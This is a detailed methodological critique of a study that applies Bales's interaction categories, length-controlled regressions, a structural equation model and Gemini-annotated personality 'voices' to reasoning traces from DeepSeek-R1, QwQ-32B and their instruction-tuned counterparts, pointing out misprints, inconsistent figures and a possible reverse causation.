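Applying a scheme for meetings to a text with one writer draws on an established tradition of treating thought as inner conversation. George Herbert Mead held that people learn to think by taking over the attitudes of others and carrying on the conversation inwardly. Lev Vygotsky observed that young children talk aloud to themselves while working on a problem, and argued that this speech, which they first learned with other people, later becomes silent. Mikhail Bakhtin found a similar pattern in Dostoevsky's novels, where Raskolnikov's private thoughts are full of replies to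 absent people. If thinking has this form, categories for discussion should fit a written record of it. Language models also learn from human writing, much of which is dialogue.

In a footnote, Bales says he sees "no particular incongruity" in treating a personality as an interaction system, provided one means a system of acts and not a system of "persons". His observers could also use the symbol y to score acts that a member directed at himself. This supports counting doubts and agreements in DeepSeek-R1's traces, but the footnote rules out the further step of treating them as the contributions of different members.

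The main difficulty is that the study keeps only the category from a Bales score and drops the speaker and the addressee, so "agrees" can mean either that one voice accepts another's proposal or that a writer is satisfied with a calculation. *Use of the Bales model for analysis of small group communications* applied the scheme to text-based online conferences and found that, as in face-to-face groups, the members who sent the most messages tended to receive the most. That result depends on knowing who wrote each message and to whom, so researchers can't look for the same pattern in a reasoning trace until they have decided where the voices are.

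Solidarity and antagonism, the only two roles whose definitions refer to another person's status, are nearly absent from DeepSeek-R1's traces. In Bales's groups, they made up 1.0% and 2.4% of all acts. At those rates, an average DeepSeek-R1 trace of about 72 counted acts would contain roughly 0.8 instances of solidarity and 1.7 of antagonism. A polite committee might show neither in a whole meeting, so their absence from one trace would prove little. Politeness is a less plausible explanation for their near-absence from more than eight thousand traces. The remaining roles are ones a person can perform alone, such as wondering about something or accepting a result.

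In one way, Mead's theory makes this difficulty worse. If all careful thinking is internal conversation, a high count of these roles shows that a trace resembles careful thinking, and a person can think carefully alone. Running the role prompt on transcripts of individuals thinking aloud as they solve problems would provide a useful comparison. If those transcripts contained as much tension, agreement and asking as DeepSeek-R1's traces, researchers could not use the counts to tell a group from a single thinker.

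## Comparing reasoning models with their counterparts

An average of 3.19 conflicts per trace means little without another model's average for comparison. Kim and colleagues compared the six models in a regression on all 49,572 traces. They then fitted a second statistical model to test whether the behaviours help explain why reasoning models get more answers right.

### The regression, term by term

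Kim and colleagues first reduce each count to a yes or a no. For a given behaviour, Y is 1 if Gemini found it more than once in a trace, and 0 if Gemini found it once or not at all. The equation is:

Y = α + β(model) + γ × log(length) + μ(problem) + ε

- β is the difference between a model and a reference model, and each model has its own. The reference is DeepSeek-V3 in one version of the regression and Qwen-2.5-32B-IT in the other.
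- γ is the allowance for length, measured in words. Because of the logarithm, going from 100 words to 200 counts for as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.
- μ is a constant for each problem, known as a fixed effect, which the problem's six traces share. If a chemistry question draws a lot of doubt from every model, μ absorbs it and no model's β goes up.
- α is a baseline, and ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

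Statisticians call this a linear probability model because its terms add up to the probability that Y is 1. For question-answering, DeepSeek-R1's β relative to DeepSeek-V3 is 0.345, so on the same problem, with traces of the same length, DeepSeek-R1 is 34.5 percentage points more likely to show question-answering more than once. This does not mean that DeepSeek-R1 asks 34.5% more questions. β also gives only the difference between the two models' shares of such traces, which could be 40% for DeepSeek-V3 and 74.5% for DeepSeek-R1, or 60% and 94.5%.

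Reducing the counts to yes or no keeps a few extreme traces from distorting the comparison. Llama-3.1-8B-IT averages 2.25 conflicts per trace, with a standard deviation of 17.96. About thirty traces with 300 conflicts each would produce a spread that wide. This small model most likely got stuck repeating a line in some traces, and Gemini counted every repetition. In the regression, a trace like that counts the same as one with two conflicts. But the regression also ignores any real difference between two conflicts and ten.

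### Results for the two pairs

The table gives each β in percentage points, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Behaviour or group of roles | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | 34.5 (32.8 to 36.1) | 45.9 (44.4 to 47.5) |
| Perspective shift | 21.3 (19.7 to 23.0) | 37.8 (36.2 to 39.4) |
| Conflict of perspectives | 1.2 (−0.3 to 2.7) | 29.3 (27.7 to 30.8) |
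| Reconciliation | 19.1 (17.6 to 20.7) | 34.4 (32.8 to 36.0) |
| Asking | 18.9 (17.6 to 20.3) | 20.0 (18.6 to 21.5) |
| Giving | −0.9 (−1.2 to −0.6) | −0.8 (−1.1 to −0.5) |
| Positive roles | 27.8 (26.3 to 29.3) | 31.2 (29.6 to 32.7) |
| Negative roles | 16.2 (14.7 to 17.6) | 45.0 (43.6 to 46.3) |

All but one of the differences are statistically significant, but with 8,262 problems even small differences easily reach significance. The 0.9-point gap in giving, for example, has a p-value below one in a hundred million. The sizes of the differences are more informative, and most are large.

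The exception is conflict of perspectives in DeepSeek-R1 (p = .127). The interval is narrow and excludes any advantage above 2.7 points, so too little data is unlikely to explain the non-significant result. After controlling for length, DeepSeek-R1 is about as likely as DeepSeek-V3 to show repeated conflict. This is awkward for the hypothesis, because conflict is what most distinguishes a debate from a monologue. The abstract's list of conversational behaviours includes the other three but omits conflict. In their discussion, though, Kim and colleagues write that these patterns "rarely occur in non-reasoning models", even when they control for length. Conflict and question-answering are not rare in DeepSeek-V3, which averages 1.50 and 3.07 instances per trace, respectively.

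QwQ-32B does show more conflict than its counterpart, by 29.3 points. The evidence that reasoning models show more conflict at a given length therefore comes from only one of the two model pairs.

DeepSeek-R1's higher score on negative roles doesn't necessarily contradict its result on conflict, because negative roles include tension as well as disagreement. In these traces, tension mostly means expressing uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1 averages 3.82 instances of tension per trace and DeepSeek-V3 averages 0.14. The ratio is much smaller for disagreement, with averages of 2.56 and 0.49. DeepSeek-R1 therefore seems to differ from DeepSeek-V3 more in how often it hedges than in how often it contradicts itself.

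The results for questions also depend on which prompt Gemini followed. With the conversational prompt, it found about three instances of question-answering in an average DeepSeek-V3 trace. With the Bales prompt, it found only about one request for information, opinions or suggestions per hundred of the same traces. Both counts can be right only if most of the "questions" in DeepSeek-V3's traces are attempts followed by results, which the conversational prompt allows Gemini to count as question-answering. The 18.9-point difference in asking is probably the better estimate of how much more often DeepSeek-R1's traces contain repeated requests.

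The negative figures for giving look like a side effect of the method. DeepSeek-R1 gives orientation 3.6 times as often as DeepSeek-V3, yet its β is below zero. Nearly every trace from either model gives information more than once, so the two models' scores can barely differ. The regression predicts higher scores for longer traces, but DeepSeek-R1's long traces cannot score above 100%, so they fall short of the prediction and β comes out negative.

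Kim and colleagues ran the same regression on the Jaccard index, their measure of whether paired roles appear in the same trace.

| Row in the results | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Asking alone | 0.189 (t = 27.47) | 0.200 (t = 27.21) |
| Index labelled asking and giving | 0.222 (t = 30.21) | 0.284 (t = 37.36) |
| Index labelled positive and negative | 0.189 (t = 27.47) | 0.200 (t = 27.24) |

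The two index labels may be swapped, because the first and last rows match. If so, the true increases are 0.222 for positive roles and 0.284 for negative roles, and both indices still rise.

### What the length control can settle

Reasoning models write much longer traces than their counterparts, so any given feature tends to appear more times in them. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* illustrates the problem with the word "the". Reasoning models use it more times per trace because they write more, but a naive analyst might conclude that it is a key part of reasoning.

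| Mean per trace | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio | QwQ-32B | Qwen-2.5-32B-IT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | 6.74 | 3.07 | 2.2 | 6.68 | 2.35 | 2.8 |
| Perspective shift | 3.47 | 1.09 | 3.2 | 5.41 | 0.79 | 6.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 3.19 | 1.50 | 2.1 | 5.27 | 0.97 | 5.4 |
| Reconciliation | 1.97 | 0.61 | 3.2 | 2.52 | 0.41 | 6.1 |
| Giving orientation | 29.67 | 8.26 | 3.6 | 26.17 | 7.00 | 3.7 |
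| All twelve Bales roles | 71.78 | 15.50 | 4.6 | 80.56 | 12.51 | 6.4 |

DeepSeek-R1's traces contain about twice as many conflicts as DeepSeek-V3's, but 3.6 times as many statements of fact. Relative to the amount of information they give, they contain fewer of all four conversational behaviours than DeepSeek-V3's. By contrast, QwQ-32B's shifts, conflicts and reconciliations all increase by a larger factor over its counterpart's than its statements of fact do.

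These ratios probably understate the shifts and conflicts in DeepSeek-R1's traces a little. Gemini seems to miss more of them in long texts than in short ones, so the undercount would be largest for the models that write the most.

A made-up example shows how the regression can shrink a large raw gap to almost nothing. Suppose that 80% of DeepSeek-R1's traces and 47% of DeepSeek-V3's show conflict more than once, that DeepSeek-R1's traces are eight times as long, and that γ is 0.15. The natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.08, so length accounts for 0.15 × 2.08 ≈ 0.31, or 31 of the 33 points, which leaves only 2 points for the difference between the models. The published results don't include the real γ, so readers can't tell how large the actual adjustment for length was.

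The control tests only whether a model shows a behaviour more often than the length of its traces would predict. For most of the behaviours, reasoning models do. This rules out the simplest objection, that they merely write more of the same.

The regression does not show what would happen if DeepSeek-V3 wrote traces as long as DeepSeek-R1's. If DeepSeek-V3 rarely or never writes traces that long, there are few to compare, and the regression has to extend a trend beyond the data. It also fits the same trend to all six models, so traces from Llama-3.1-8B-IT, for example, affect how much conflict it predicts in a long trace by DeepSeek-R1.

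Unlike the choice of problem, length is what economists call a "bad control", because training itself made the reasoning models write at length. Doubting a step and reworking it takes words. If conflict is part of what makes DeepSeek-R1's traces long, then comparing traces of equal length removes some of the difference the study is meant to measure, and the 1.2 points are an underestimate. The raw gap has the opposite problem, because it includes every conflict that comes from writing more, whatever the reason for the extra length.

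The LessWrong reader is reassured that the effects occur with and without the correction for length, which is a fair reason to worry less about most of the behaviours. Conflict in DeepSeek-R1 is an exception, since its average is twice DeepSeek-V3's before the correction and the difference almost disappears after it. A more direct test would cut each DeepSeek-R1 trace to the length of DeepSeek-V3's trace on the same problem and have Gemini count again. This would avoid relying on an assumed trend, though the comparison would still be imperfect because the opening of a long trace serves a different purpose from a complete short one.

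### Harder problems

If conversation helps with reasoning, a model should produce more of it when a problem is difficult. Kim and colleagues measured difficulty in two ways. They had Gemini rate how difficult each problem would be for "a capable language model" with no worked examples, from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). They also counted how many of the four instruction-tuned models got the problem wrong, giving a score from 0 to 4.

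On a sample of 50 problems, Gemini's ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-5.2's (ICC(3,1) = .745). Across the 7,738 problems with gradable answers, the rank correlation between Gemini's ratings and the models' errors was .526. Kim and colleagues call this strong, but "moderate" would be more accurate, because one ranking leaves about 72% of the variation in the other unexplained. The error count is also limited because it can take only five values and measures what is hard for models that do not reason at length.

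The supplement lists the ten tasks Gemini rated hardest and the ten it rated easiest. Seven of them show the trend and its exceptions.

| Task | Gemini's rating | Models wrong, of 4 | Question-answering | Shifts | Conflicts | Reconciliations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Diamond set | 5.47 | 2.43 | 6.53 | 7.14 | 6.57 | 2.94 |
| MATH, geometry | 4.35 | 2.43 | 8.32 | 5.75 | 4.13 | 3.39 |
| Logical fallacies | 4.15 | 0.69 | 2.82 | 3.96 | 2.05 | 1.22 |
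| Disambiguation | 2.01 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 3.74 | 3.15 | 1.58 |
| Shuffled objects | 1.67 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 2.46 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Boolean expressions | 1.17 | 0.15 | 1.09 | 1.46 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Logical deduction | 1.08 | 0.43 | 2.68 | 3.84 | 3.12 | 1.48 |

All four behaviours are far more common on graduate-level science problems than on Boolean expressions. The LessWrong reader estimates from one of the paper's charts that problems average 3.6 on the difficulty scale when the trace contains the conversational features and 2.3 when it does not.

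Difficulty does not explain all the differences between tasks, and the kind of work probably matters too. Gemini rated logical deduction the easiest task, yet traces on that task contain more conflicts than those on logical fallacies, which Gemini rated three points harder. Logical deduction means putting objects in order from a set of clues, so a model has arrangements to try and reject. Tracking shuffled objects only requires following a list of swaps, which leaves little to disagree about. Among the hard tasks, geometry has the most question-answering and graduate-level science has the most conflict.

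These averages are also not adjusted for length. Hard problems presumably call for longer traces, which have room for more of each behaviour. The trend therefore fits the hypothesis, but it would also appear if a model wrote in the same style throughout and wrote more on hard problems.

The supplement does not specify which model produced the traces behind these averages. DeepSeek-R1 best matches the figures for shifts and conflicts, but even its question-answering figures do not fit. The twenty listed tasks cover just over half of all the problems and average about 4.2 instances of question-answering. For DeepSeek-R1's overall mean to be 6.74, the remaining tasks would have to average more than 9, but none of the listed tasks exceeds 8.32. One of the two supplementary tables probably contains an error or comes from a different round of annotation.

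### The structural equation model

To examine how the behaviours relate to accuracy, Kim and colleagues fitted a structural equation model, a set of regressions in which the outcome of one can be an input to another. It contains the four conversational behaviours and the four groups of Bales roles, which the paper calls social behaviours. It also contains four cognitive behaviours: checking a result, abandoning a failed approach, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. In simplified form, the equations are:

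Social = λ × Reasoning + ε

Cognitive = φ × Reasoning + Σ(ψ × Social) + ε

Correct = β × Reasoning + Σ(δ × Social) + Σ(θ × Cognitive) + κ × log(length) + ε

The variable "Reasoning" is 1 if DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B wrote the trace and 0 if an instruction-tuned model did. The variable "Correct" is 1 if the answer was right. This analysis uses the number of times each behaviour occurs, whereas the earlier one used only whether it occurred.

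Multiplying two coefficients gives the part of the accuracy advantage that operates through a behaviour. The reasoning models' traces contain 4.013 more instances of question-answering than their counterparts' traces (λ), and each instance is associated with a 0.009 increase in the probability of a correct answer (δ). The product is 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. The last column of the table gives this product for each of the eight social behaviours.

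| Social behaviour | Extra instances in reasoning models (λ) | Link to accuracy, per instance (δ) | Product, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | 4.013 | 0.009 | 3.6 |
| Perspective shift | 3.273 | −0.006 | −2.0 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 2.764 | −0.006 | −1.7 |
| Reconciliation | 1.748 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Asking | 3.276 | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Giving | 46.810 | 0.000 | about 0 |
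| Positive roles | 4.017 | 0.020 | 8.0 |
| Negative roles | 9.177 | −0.001 | −0.9 |

The products add up to between 7 and 8 points, close to the 0.07 that Kim and colleagues report for the social pathway. Positive roles contribute 8.0 points. Question-answering adds 3.6, and perspective shift and conflict together subtract about the same amount.

Surprisingly for a society of thought, traces with more shifts or more conflicts were slightly less likely to be right, other things being equal, and both links are statistically significant. Conflict could still help indirectly by prompting a model to check its work, but based on the printed coefficients, this effect is only about a tenth of a percentage point per conflict. Most of the advantage in the social pathway comes from positive roles, which in these traces are nearly all expressions of agreement.

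If Llama-3.1-8B-IT did get stuck in loops, that may explain the small negative links, because some of its traces would have both very high counts of questions, shifts and conflicts and wrong answers. The yes-or-no regression limits the influence of such traces, but this statistical model uses the full counts. Rerunning it without the most extreme traces would show whether the negative links remain.

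The model also lacks two of the study's safeguards. It pools both reasoning models and compares them with all four instruction-tuned ones, including the two Llama models, so it doesn't use the matched pairs. It also includes length in the equation for accuracy but not in the one for social behaviours. The 2.764 extra conflicts are therefore a raw difference, and DeepSeek-R1's share of it largely disappears when the earlier regression controls for length.

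### Pathways that do not add up

Kim and colleagues define the total effect of being a reasoning model as the sum of four pathways. One of these is the direct effect, the part of the advantage that none of the measured behaviours explains. Their text and supplementary table give different values for it.

| Pathway | In the text | Calculated from the supplementary table |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0.06 | 0.253 (printed) |
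| Through social behaviours | 0.07 | about 0.08 |
| Through cognitive behaviours | −0.00 | about 0.00 |
| Through social, then cognitive behaviours | 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| Sum of the four | 0.14 | about 0.34 |
| Total effect reported | 0.26 | none printed |

The three indirect pathways match, apart from rounding. The direct effects are far apart, and neither one produces the reported total of 0.26.

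An earlier draft may explain part of this discrepancy. The two pathways that involve social behaviours make up about a quarter of the total effect if the direct effect is taken from the table, which fits the "more than 20%" in the figure caption. They make up nearly 60% if it is taken from the text, which is close to the superseded figure of "over 60%". The 0.06 may therefore be left over from that draft, but this is only an inference and doesn't explain the 0.26.

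The formula for the last pathway also seems to contain a misprint. The pathway runs from reasoning models to social behaviours, then to cognitive behaviours, then to accuracy, so the formula should multiply λ, ψ and θ, but it has δ in place of λ. The calculation was probably right, since using λ gives the reported 0.01 and using δ gives practically zero.

Without a corrected version of the paper, the supplementary table is the better source, because it agrees with the caption and its coefficients reproduce the indirect pathways. By its figures, the behaviours Gemini counted leave about three quarters of the accuracy advantage unexplained. If the table is right, the abstract goes too far in saying that the behaviours and roles account for that advantage.

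None of the four pathways includes length, so the total effect estimates the advantage of reasoning models at equal length. The difference in accuracy that a user would see could be much smaller. In the table, the coefficient for length is −0.134, so a trace twice as long as another is about 9 percentage points less likely to be right. Writing more may not itself do harm, since models tend to write more when they struggle with a problem. But if reasoning models write five times as much as their counterparts, the length term lowers their predicted accuracy by about 22 points, nearly cancelling the direct effect of 25.

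### Agreement that comes after the answer

The arrows in a structural equation model represent assumptions about the direction of influence. Kim and colleagues draw them from behaviours to accuracy, but a model in which some of the influence ran the other way would fit much the same correlations. Positive roles are the obvious candidate for this reverse influence, because finding the answer could prompt positive statements in the trace.

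A trace from one of the paper's later experiments shows how this could happen. A small model has to combine 46, 54, 52 and 77 to make 75. After many failed attempts, it calculates that 46 + 54 is 100 and 52 − 77 is −25, and writes "Oh, wait, that works!" It checks the sum, writes "Yes, that's it!", checks again and adds "Perfect!" Gemini would probably count all three remarks as positive roles, but they come after the solution, so they can't have helped the model find it.

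The same reasoning applies to shifts and conflicts. A model that keeps failing has to keep changing its approach and rejecting its results, so failure would produce high counts of both. Under reverse causation, agreement should correlate positively with correct answers, and shifts and conflicts should correlate negatively, as in the table. If debate led to better answers, we would expect the first correlation but not the other two. Kim and colleagues did not test for reverse causation, and the correlations alone cannot confirm it.

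Agreement may well also make a correct answer more likely, by letting the model accept a sound idea and stop reconsidering it. In the chemistry trace, for example, DeepSeek-R1 writes "Yes, that makes sense" and moves on to the next steps. Counts taken over the whole trace do not distinguish this remark from a "Perfect!" at the end.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research in which removing half of the steps from chains of thought barely reduced a model's performance. Weiyan Shi, one of the researchers, warned that the written steps "may not be linked to the final output". The finding may not apply to DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B, and the remaining half may have mattered a great deal. Still, the finding makes it risky to assume that a remark contributed to an answer because it appears in the same trace.

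The LessWrong reader thinks the analysis strengthens the case by quantifying a plausible route from dialogue to accuracy, but agrees that it cannot prove causation. Even this seems to overstate the support, given the negative links for conflict and shifts. Kim and colleagues' existing traces would allow a sharper test. Gemini could mark where each trace first states its final answer, and the researchers could count positive roles only before that point. If the link to accuracy shrank sharply, most of the social pathway would reflect a correct answer already reached rather than help produce it.

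## Identifying separate voices and giving them personalities

The counts of conversational behaviours and Bales roles leave out who is speaking. To fill that gap, Kim and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro divide each trace into voices, which they call perspectives. Gemini had three tasks:

1. Decide how many perspectives the trace contains.
2. Answer a ten-item personality questionnaire as each perspective, and describe its expertise.
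3. Mark where each perspective speaks.

From the answers and descriptions, the researchers calculated how much the voices within a trace differ, and compared the models.

### What counts as a voice

The prompt defines a perspective as "a distinct cognitive perspective or reasoning role within the text" and lists seven signs of one:

- transitional words, with the examples "however", "but", "alternatively", "wait", "let me check", "actually" and "on the other hand"
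- a change of cognitive role, such as from calculation to verification or error correction
- a new purpose or way of proceeding
- second thoughts and corrections
- a move to another part of the problem
- specialist knowledge
- signs of personality

Gemini must apply this definition consistently, "treating each identifiable shift as a boundary between perspectives".

Suppose someone doing arithmetic alone writes, "7 × 8 is 54. Wait, let me check. Actually, it's 56." This text contains three of the listed expressions, a move from calculation to verification, and a correction. The rule puts a boundary after "54", with a calculating voice before it and a checking voice after it. Because of how the rule defines a voice, a text that corrects itself will tend to yield several. If Gemini finds more voices in DeepSeek-R1's traces than in DeepSeek-V3's, part of the reason is that DeepSeek-R1 reconsiders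 more often.

Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether words like "wait" and "but" are characteristic of conversation. Using the same words in the prompt to identify voices is a serious problem for the study because it assumes part of the answer.

The last two signs on the list create a similar problem for the diversity measurements. If Gemini separates voices partly because they differ in knowledge or personality, the resulting voices are bound to differ somewhat in those respects.

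The researchers have good grounds for counting voices this way. They define a perspective as a role, and roles are real features of a text. For example, remembering a chemical reaction is a different activity from checking whether it applies. Gemini followed the same instructions for all six models, so a consistent difference between models reflects some difference in what they wrote. The boundary rule does not fix the number of voices, because a voice can return later and Gemini has to recognise it. Gemini also estimated the number of speakers well in transcripts of human debates with the speaker labels removed, so the number of voices is unlikely to be just noise. But a debate has a known number of speakers, whereas a trace with five roles could equally be one writer doing five kinds of work.

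### Five voices in the chemistry trace

Gemini found five voices in DeepSeek-R1's trace on the organic chemistry question. The table lists the name Gemini gave each voice, a shortened description, and scores from 1 to 5 for extraversion (E), agreeableness (A), conscientiousness (C), neuroticism (N) and openness (O).

| Voice | What it does, according to Gemini | E | A | C | N | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
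| Planner/Executor | Breaks the problem down and predicts each step | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Associative Expert | Recalls similar reactions | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Visualizer/Builder | Tries to construct and name complex molecules | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Critical Verifier | Questions assumptions and looks for errors | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Pragmatist/Strategist | Considers the answer choices and makes a final decision | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

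The transitional words seem to have strongly influenced how Gemini assigned segments to voices. It assigned 15 of the excerpt's 57 segments to the Critical Verifier, and ten of those open with "But" or "Actually". No other voice has a segment that opens with either word. Some of the Associative Expert's segments also have recognisable openings, such as "I recall" and "Upon searching my memory".

One stretch of the trace does read like a discussion. The Associative Expert recalls that a related benzene compound reacts with sodium iodide to form o-xylylene. The Critical Verifier objects that the compound in the question is not benzene. The Associative Expert brings up the benzene reaction again, and the Critical Verifier repeats the objection, but then works out that the compound in the question would form o-xylylene too. These passages could have been written by two chemists, one of whom doubts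 the other's analogy and then accepts it, or by one chemist working alone.

Gemini did not apply the boundary rule literally. In the line that ends "derivative? No.", Gemini assigned both the proposed name and its rejection to the Critical Verifier. It also assigned the whole survey of sodium iodide's possible effects to the Associative Expert, even though that passage contains the word "but" six times.

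The survey shows a discrepancy between two of the study's measurements. Gemini counted five conflicts of perspectives in this passage when given the prompt for conversational behaviours, but found only one perspective when given the prompts for identifying voices. Both results can be right only if "perspective" means something different in each prompt, so a conflict counted under the first prompt is not necessarily a disagreement between two of the voices.

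The Pragmatist/Strategist's description does not match its part in the excerpt. It speaks in only a few segments, with lines such as "I found a better way", and neither weighs the answer choices nor makes a final decision. Gemini probably based the description on the rest of the trace, which the supplement does not include. Gemini also wrote the profiles before it marked where each voice speaks, so the personality scores do not rate a fixed set of passages.

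### Ten questions for each voice

The scores come from the BFI-10, a short version of the Big Five Inventory, which measures the five broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. Beatrice Rammstedt and Oliver John introduced the BFI-10 in 2007 in *Measuring personality in one minute or less*. It has two items per trait, one that raises the score and one that lowers it.

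| Trait | Item that raises the score | Item that lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Is outgoing, sociable | Is reserved |
| Agreeableness | Is generally trusting | Tends to find fault with others |
| Conscientiousness | Does a thorough job | Tends to be lazy |
| Neuroticism | Gets nervous easily | Is relaxed, handles stress well |
| Openness | Has an active imagination | Has few artistic interests |

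Gemini rated each item on a five-point scale from "Disagree strongly" (1) to "Agree strongly" (5). The researchers reversed the answers in the last column by subtracting them from 6, then averaged the two numbers for each trait, giving scores from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

Each trait has only two items, so readers can work out some of Gemini's answers from the scores. The Critical Verifier's agreeableness is 1.0, the lowest possible score, so Gemini must have strongly disagreed that this voice is generally trusting and strongly agreed that it tends to find fault with others. Both answers suit a voice whose job is to look for errors, though the only "others" in the trace are the voices that Gemini identified.

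The Visualizer/Builder's openness score of 4.5 is stranger. It requires a 5 on one item and a 4 on the other, so Gemini must have disagreed, at least a little, that this voice has few artistic interests. Yet the voice's segments are about placing double bonds and naming a set of fused rings. Gemini could have answered "Neither agree nor disagree", which would have suited an item with no evidence either way. It seems to have inferred an interest in art from the effort to picture molecules.

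The same voice has the maximum neuroticism score. Its segments include several proposed names that end in "or something" and the remark "I need to name it properly." Under the Bales prompt, Gemini had coded some of these hedges as tension. The two measurements overlap, since a trace with many expressions of uncertainty will tend to have both a high tension count and a voice with a high neuroticism score.

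### Personality diversity

Kim and colleagues measure personality diversity with the standard deviation, which grows as the voices' scores spread out. They calculate it separately for each trait:

P = √[(1/N) × Σ(v − v̄)²]

N is the number of voices, v is one voice's score on the trait, and v̄ is the mean score. The paper's definition of v̄ omits the division by N, which must be a misprint because the text calls v̄ a mean.

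The five agreeableness scores in the chemistry trace are 4, 4, 3, 1 and 3, with a mean of 3. The squared differences from the mean are 1, 1, 0, 4 and 0, which average 1.2. The square root of that average, the standard deviation, is about 1.10. The neuroticism scores are 2, 1, 5, 2 and 1, and their standard deviation is about 1.47. The highest possible standard deviation is 2, which occurs when half the voices score 1 and the other half score 5.

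A single voice can account for much of the measured diversity in a personality trait. Removing the Critical Verifier lowers diversity in agreeableness from 1.10 to 0.50, and removing the Visualizer/Builder lowers diversity in neuroticism from 1.47 to 0.50.

The formula also gives every voice equal weight, however little it contributes. The Pragmatist/Strategist has only a few segments in the excerpt, but removing it would lower diversity in conscientiousness from 1.11 to 0.65. If Gemini had merged this voice with the Planner/Executor, the measured diversity of the same text would have been quite different.

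A trace with one voice scores zero for variation on every trait, because that voice's score is also the mean. This is true of both annotated DeepSeek-V3 traces, which have one voice each.

Measured diversity tends to rise with the number of voices, even when the voices are drawn from the same pool. If N voices are drawn at random, the variance among them (the square of P) averages (N − 1)/N of the pool's variance, which is zero for one voice, half for two and four fifths for five. A fair comparison between models therefore has to account for the number of voices, as Kim and colleagues do for personality diversity.

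### Expertise diversity

For each voice, Gemini also wrote a short description of its "domain expertise and cognitive function". The researchers used EmbeddingGemma-300M, a small Google model, to turn each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning as a direction in space. Texts with similar meanings get similar directions. The average of a trace's embeddings is called their centroid.

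The cosine distance between an embedding and the centroid is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The printed formula for expertise diversity is:

E = √[(1/N) × Σ(1 − cosine of the angle between e and ē)]

Here e is one voice's embedding and ē is the centroid. A trace with a single voice again scores zero.

The paper's text describes this measure as the mean cosine distance and does not mention the square root. For example, if two voices have embeddings of equal length at right angles to each other, each is 45 degrees from the centroid, so the mean cosine distance is 0.29 but its square root is 0.54.

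The paper does not specify which version produced the results. It reports a difference of 0.179 between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. If two descriptions started out identical, an increase of that size would put them about 29 degrees apart if the researchers took the square root, and about 70 degrees apart if they did not. The smaller angle seems more likely for two descriptions of work on the same problem, so the researchers probably took the square root.

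"Expertise" is also a loose term for what the descriptions contain. All five voices in the chemistry trace work on the same chemistry but do different tasks, such as recalling reactions or checking formulas. The prompt encourages such descriptions by asking for a cognitive function as well as a domain.

*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* reproduces a summary in which the researchers describe "specialized expertise spanning physics to creative writing". Some such range is unsurprising across thousands of problems in many subjects. Kim and colleagues' paper also discusses physics, finance and creative writing appearing together in one trace, but neither annotated DeepSeek-R1 trace mixes fields like this.

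Gemini wrote all the descriptions for a trace in one response, which may have exaggerated the differences between the voices, since someone asked to list five characters will usually try to make them distinct. It also answered every voice's personality questionnaire in that response, so the differences in scores may be exaggerated too. For example, once it had identified a voice as a sceptical verifier, a low agreeableness score was the obvious choice.

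In one clear mistake, the supplement describes DeepSeek-V3's voice in the chemistry trace as having expertise in "creative writing and linguistic analysis", exactly the words it uses for the model's voice in the sentence-rewriting trace. The two traces have different personality scores, so this looks like a copying error rather than a strange judgement by Gemini. It could not have affected the chemistry trace's diversity, which is zero whatever the description.

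### Seven voices for one sentence

For the third task, Gemini received a second prompt to divide the trace "by turn-taking". For each turn, it returned the voice's number and the turn's first ten words, copied exactly. A program could then search for those words and split the trace there.

The researchers appear to have written this prompt for debates. It requires separate segments for "moderator interjections" and "short time warnings", which there is no reason to expect in a model's work on a chemistry question. Its wording also presupposes that the text consists of turns.

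Gemini found seven voices in DeepSeek-R1's attempt to rewrite "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." Kim and colleagues single out two of them. A creative ideator, with the highest openness and extraversion, produces alternative sentences. A semantic fidelity checker, with low agreeableness and high neuroticism, objects when a draft changes the original meaning. In the clearest exchange, DeepSeek-R1 chooses a draft with the words "deep-seated hatred", the checker points out that "deep-seated" wasn't in the original, and another voice concludes that the rewrite should keep the original meaning.

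Gemini divided the objections among several voices by subject, so it was not relying on "but" alone here. For example, it assigned most remarks about what the instruction requires to one voice, and most remarks about redundancy or tone to another. This is better evidence of recognisable roles than the Critical Verifier's run of "But" and "Actually".

However, a voice can have a role without having a consistent point of view. The voice that makes most of the decisions keeps changing its choice of words. It first recommends "I hurled my hatred into the flames," then announces a "final choice" with a "blazing inferno", later prefers "cast" and "fire", and finally returns to "hurled" and "flames". It is more likely that Gemini grouped together one writer's successive decisions than that it found a distinct point of view.

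The difficulty is clearer in DeepSeek-V3's shorter trace for the same task. Gemini found one voice there, which it described as taking the sentence apart, generating alternatives, judging redundancy and putting together a revision. Gemini split much the same work among several voices in DeepSeek-R1's trace. Kim and colleagues see DeepSeek-V3's trace as a single generalist perspective that combines all the functions.

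The prompt lists shifts between cognitive roles as signs of separate voices, and DeepSeek-V3's paragraph contains such shifts. DeepSeek-R1 marks each change of direction with phrases such as "But note" and "Alternatively", whereas DeepSeek-V3 summarises its choices afterwards in the past tense. The number of voices identified therefore depends partly on how much of its drafting a model writes out.

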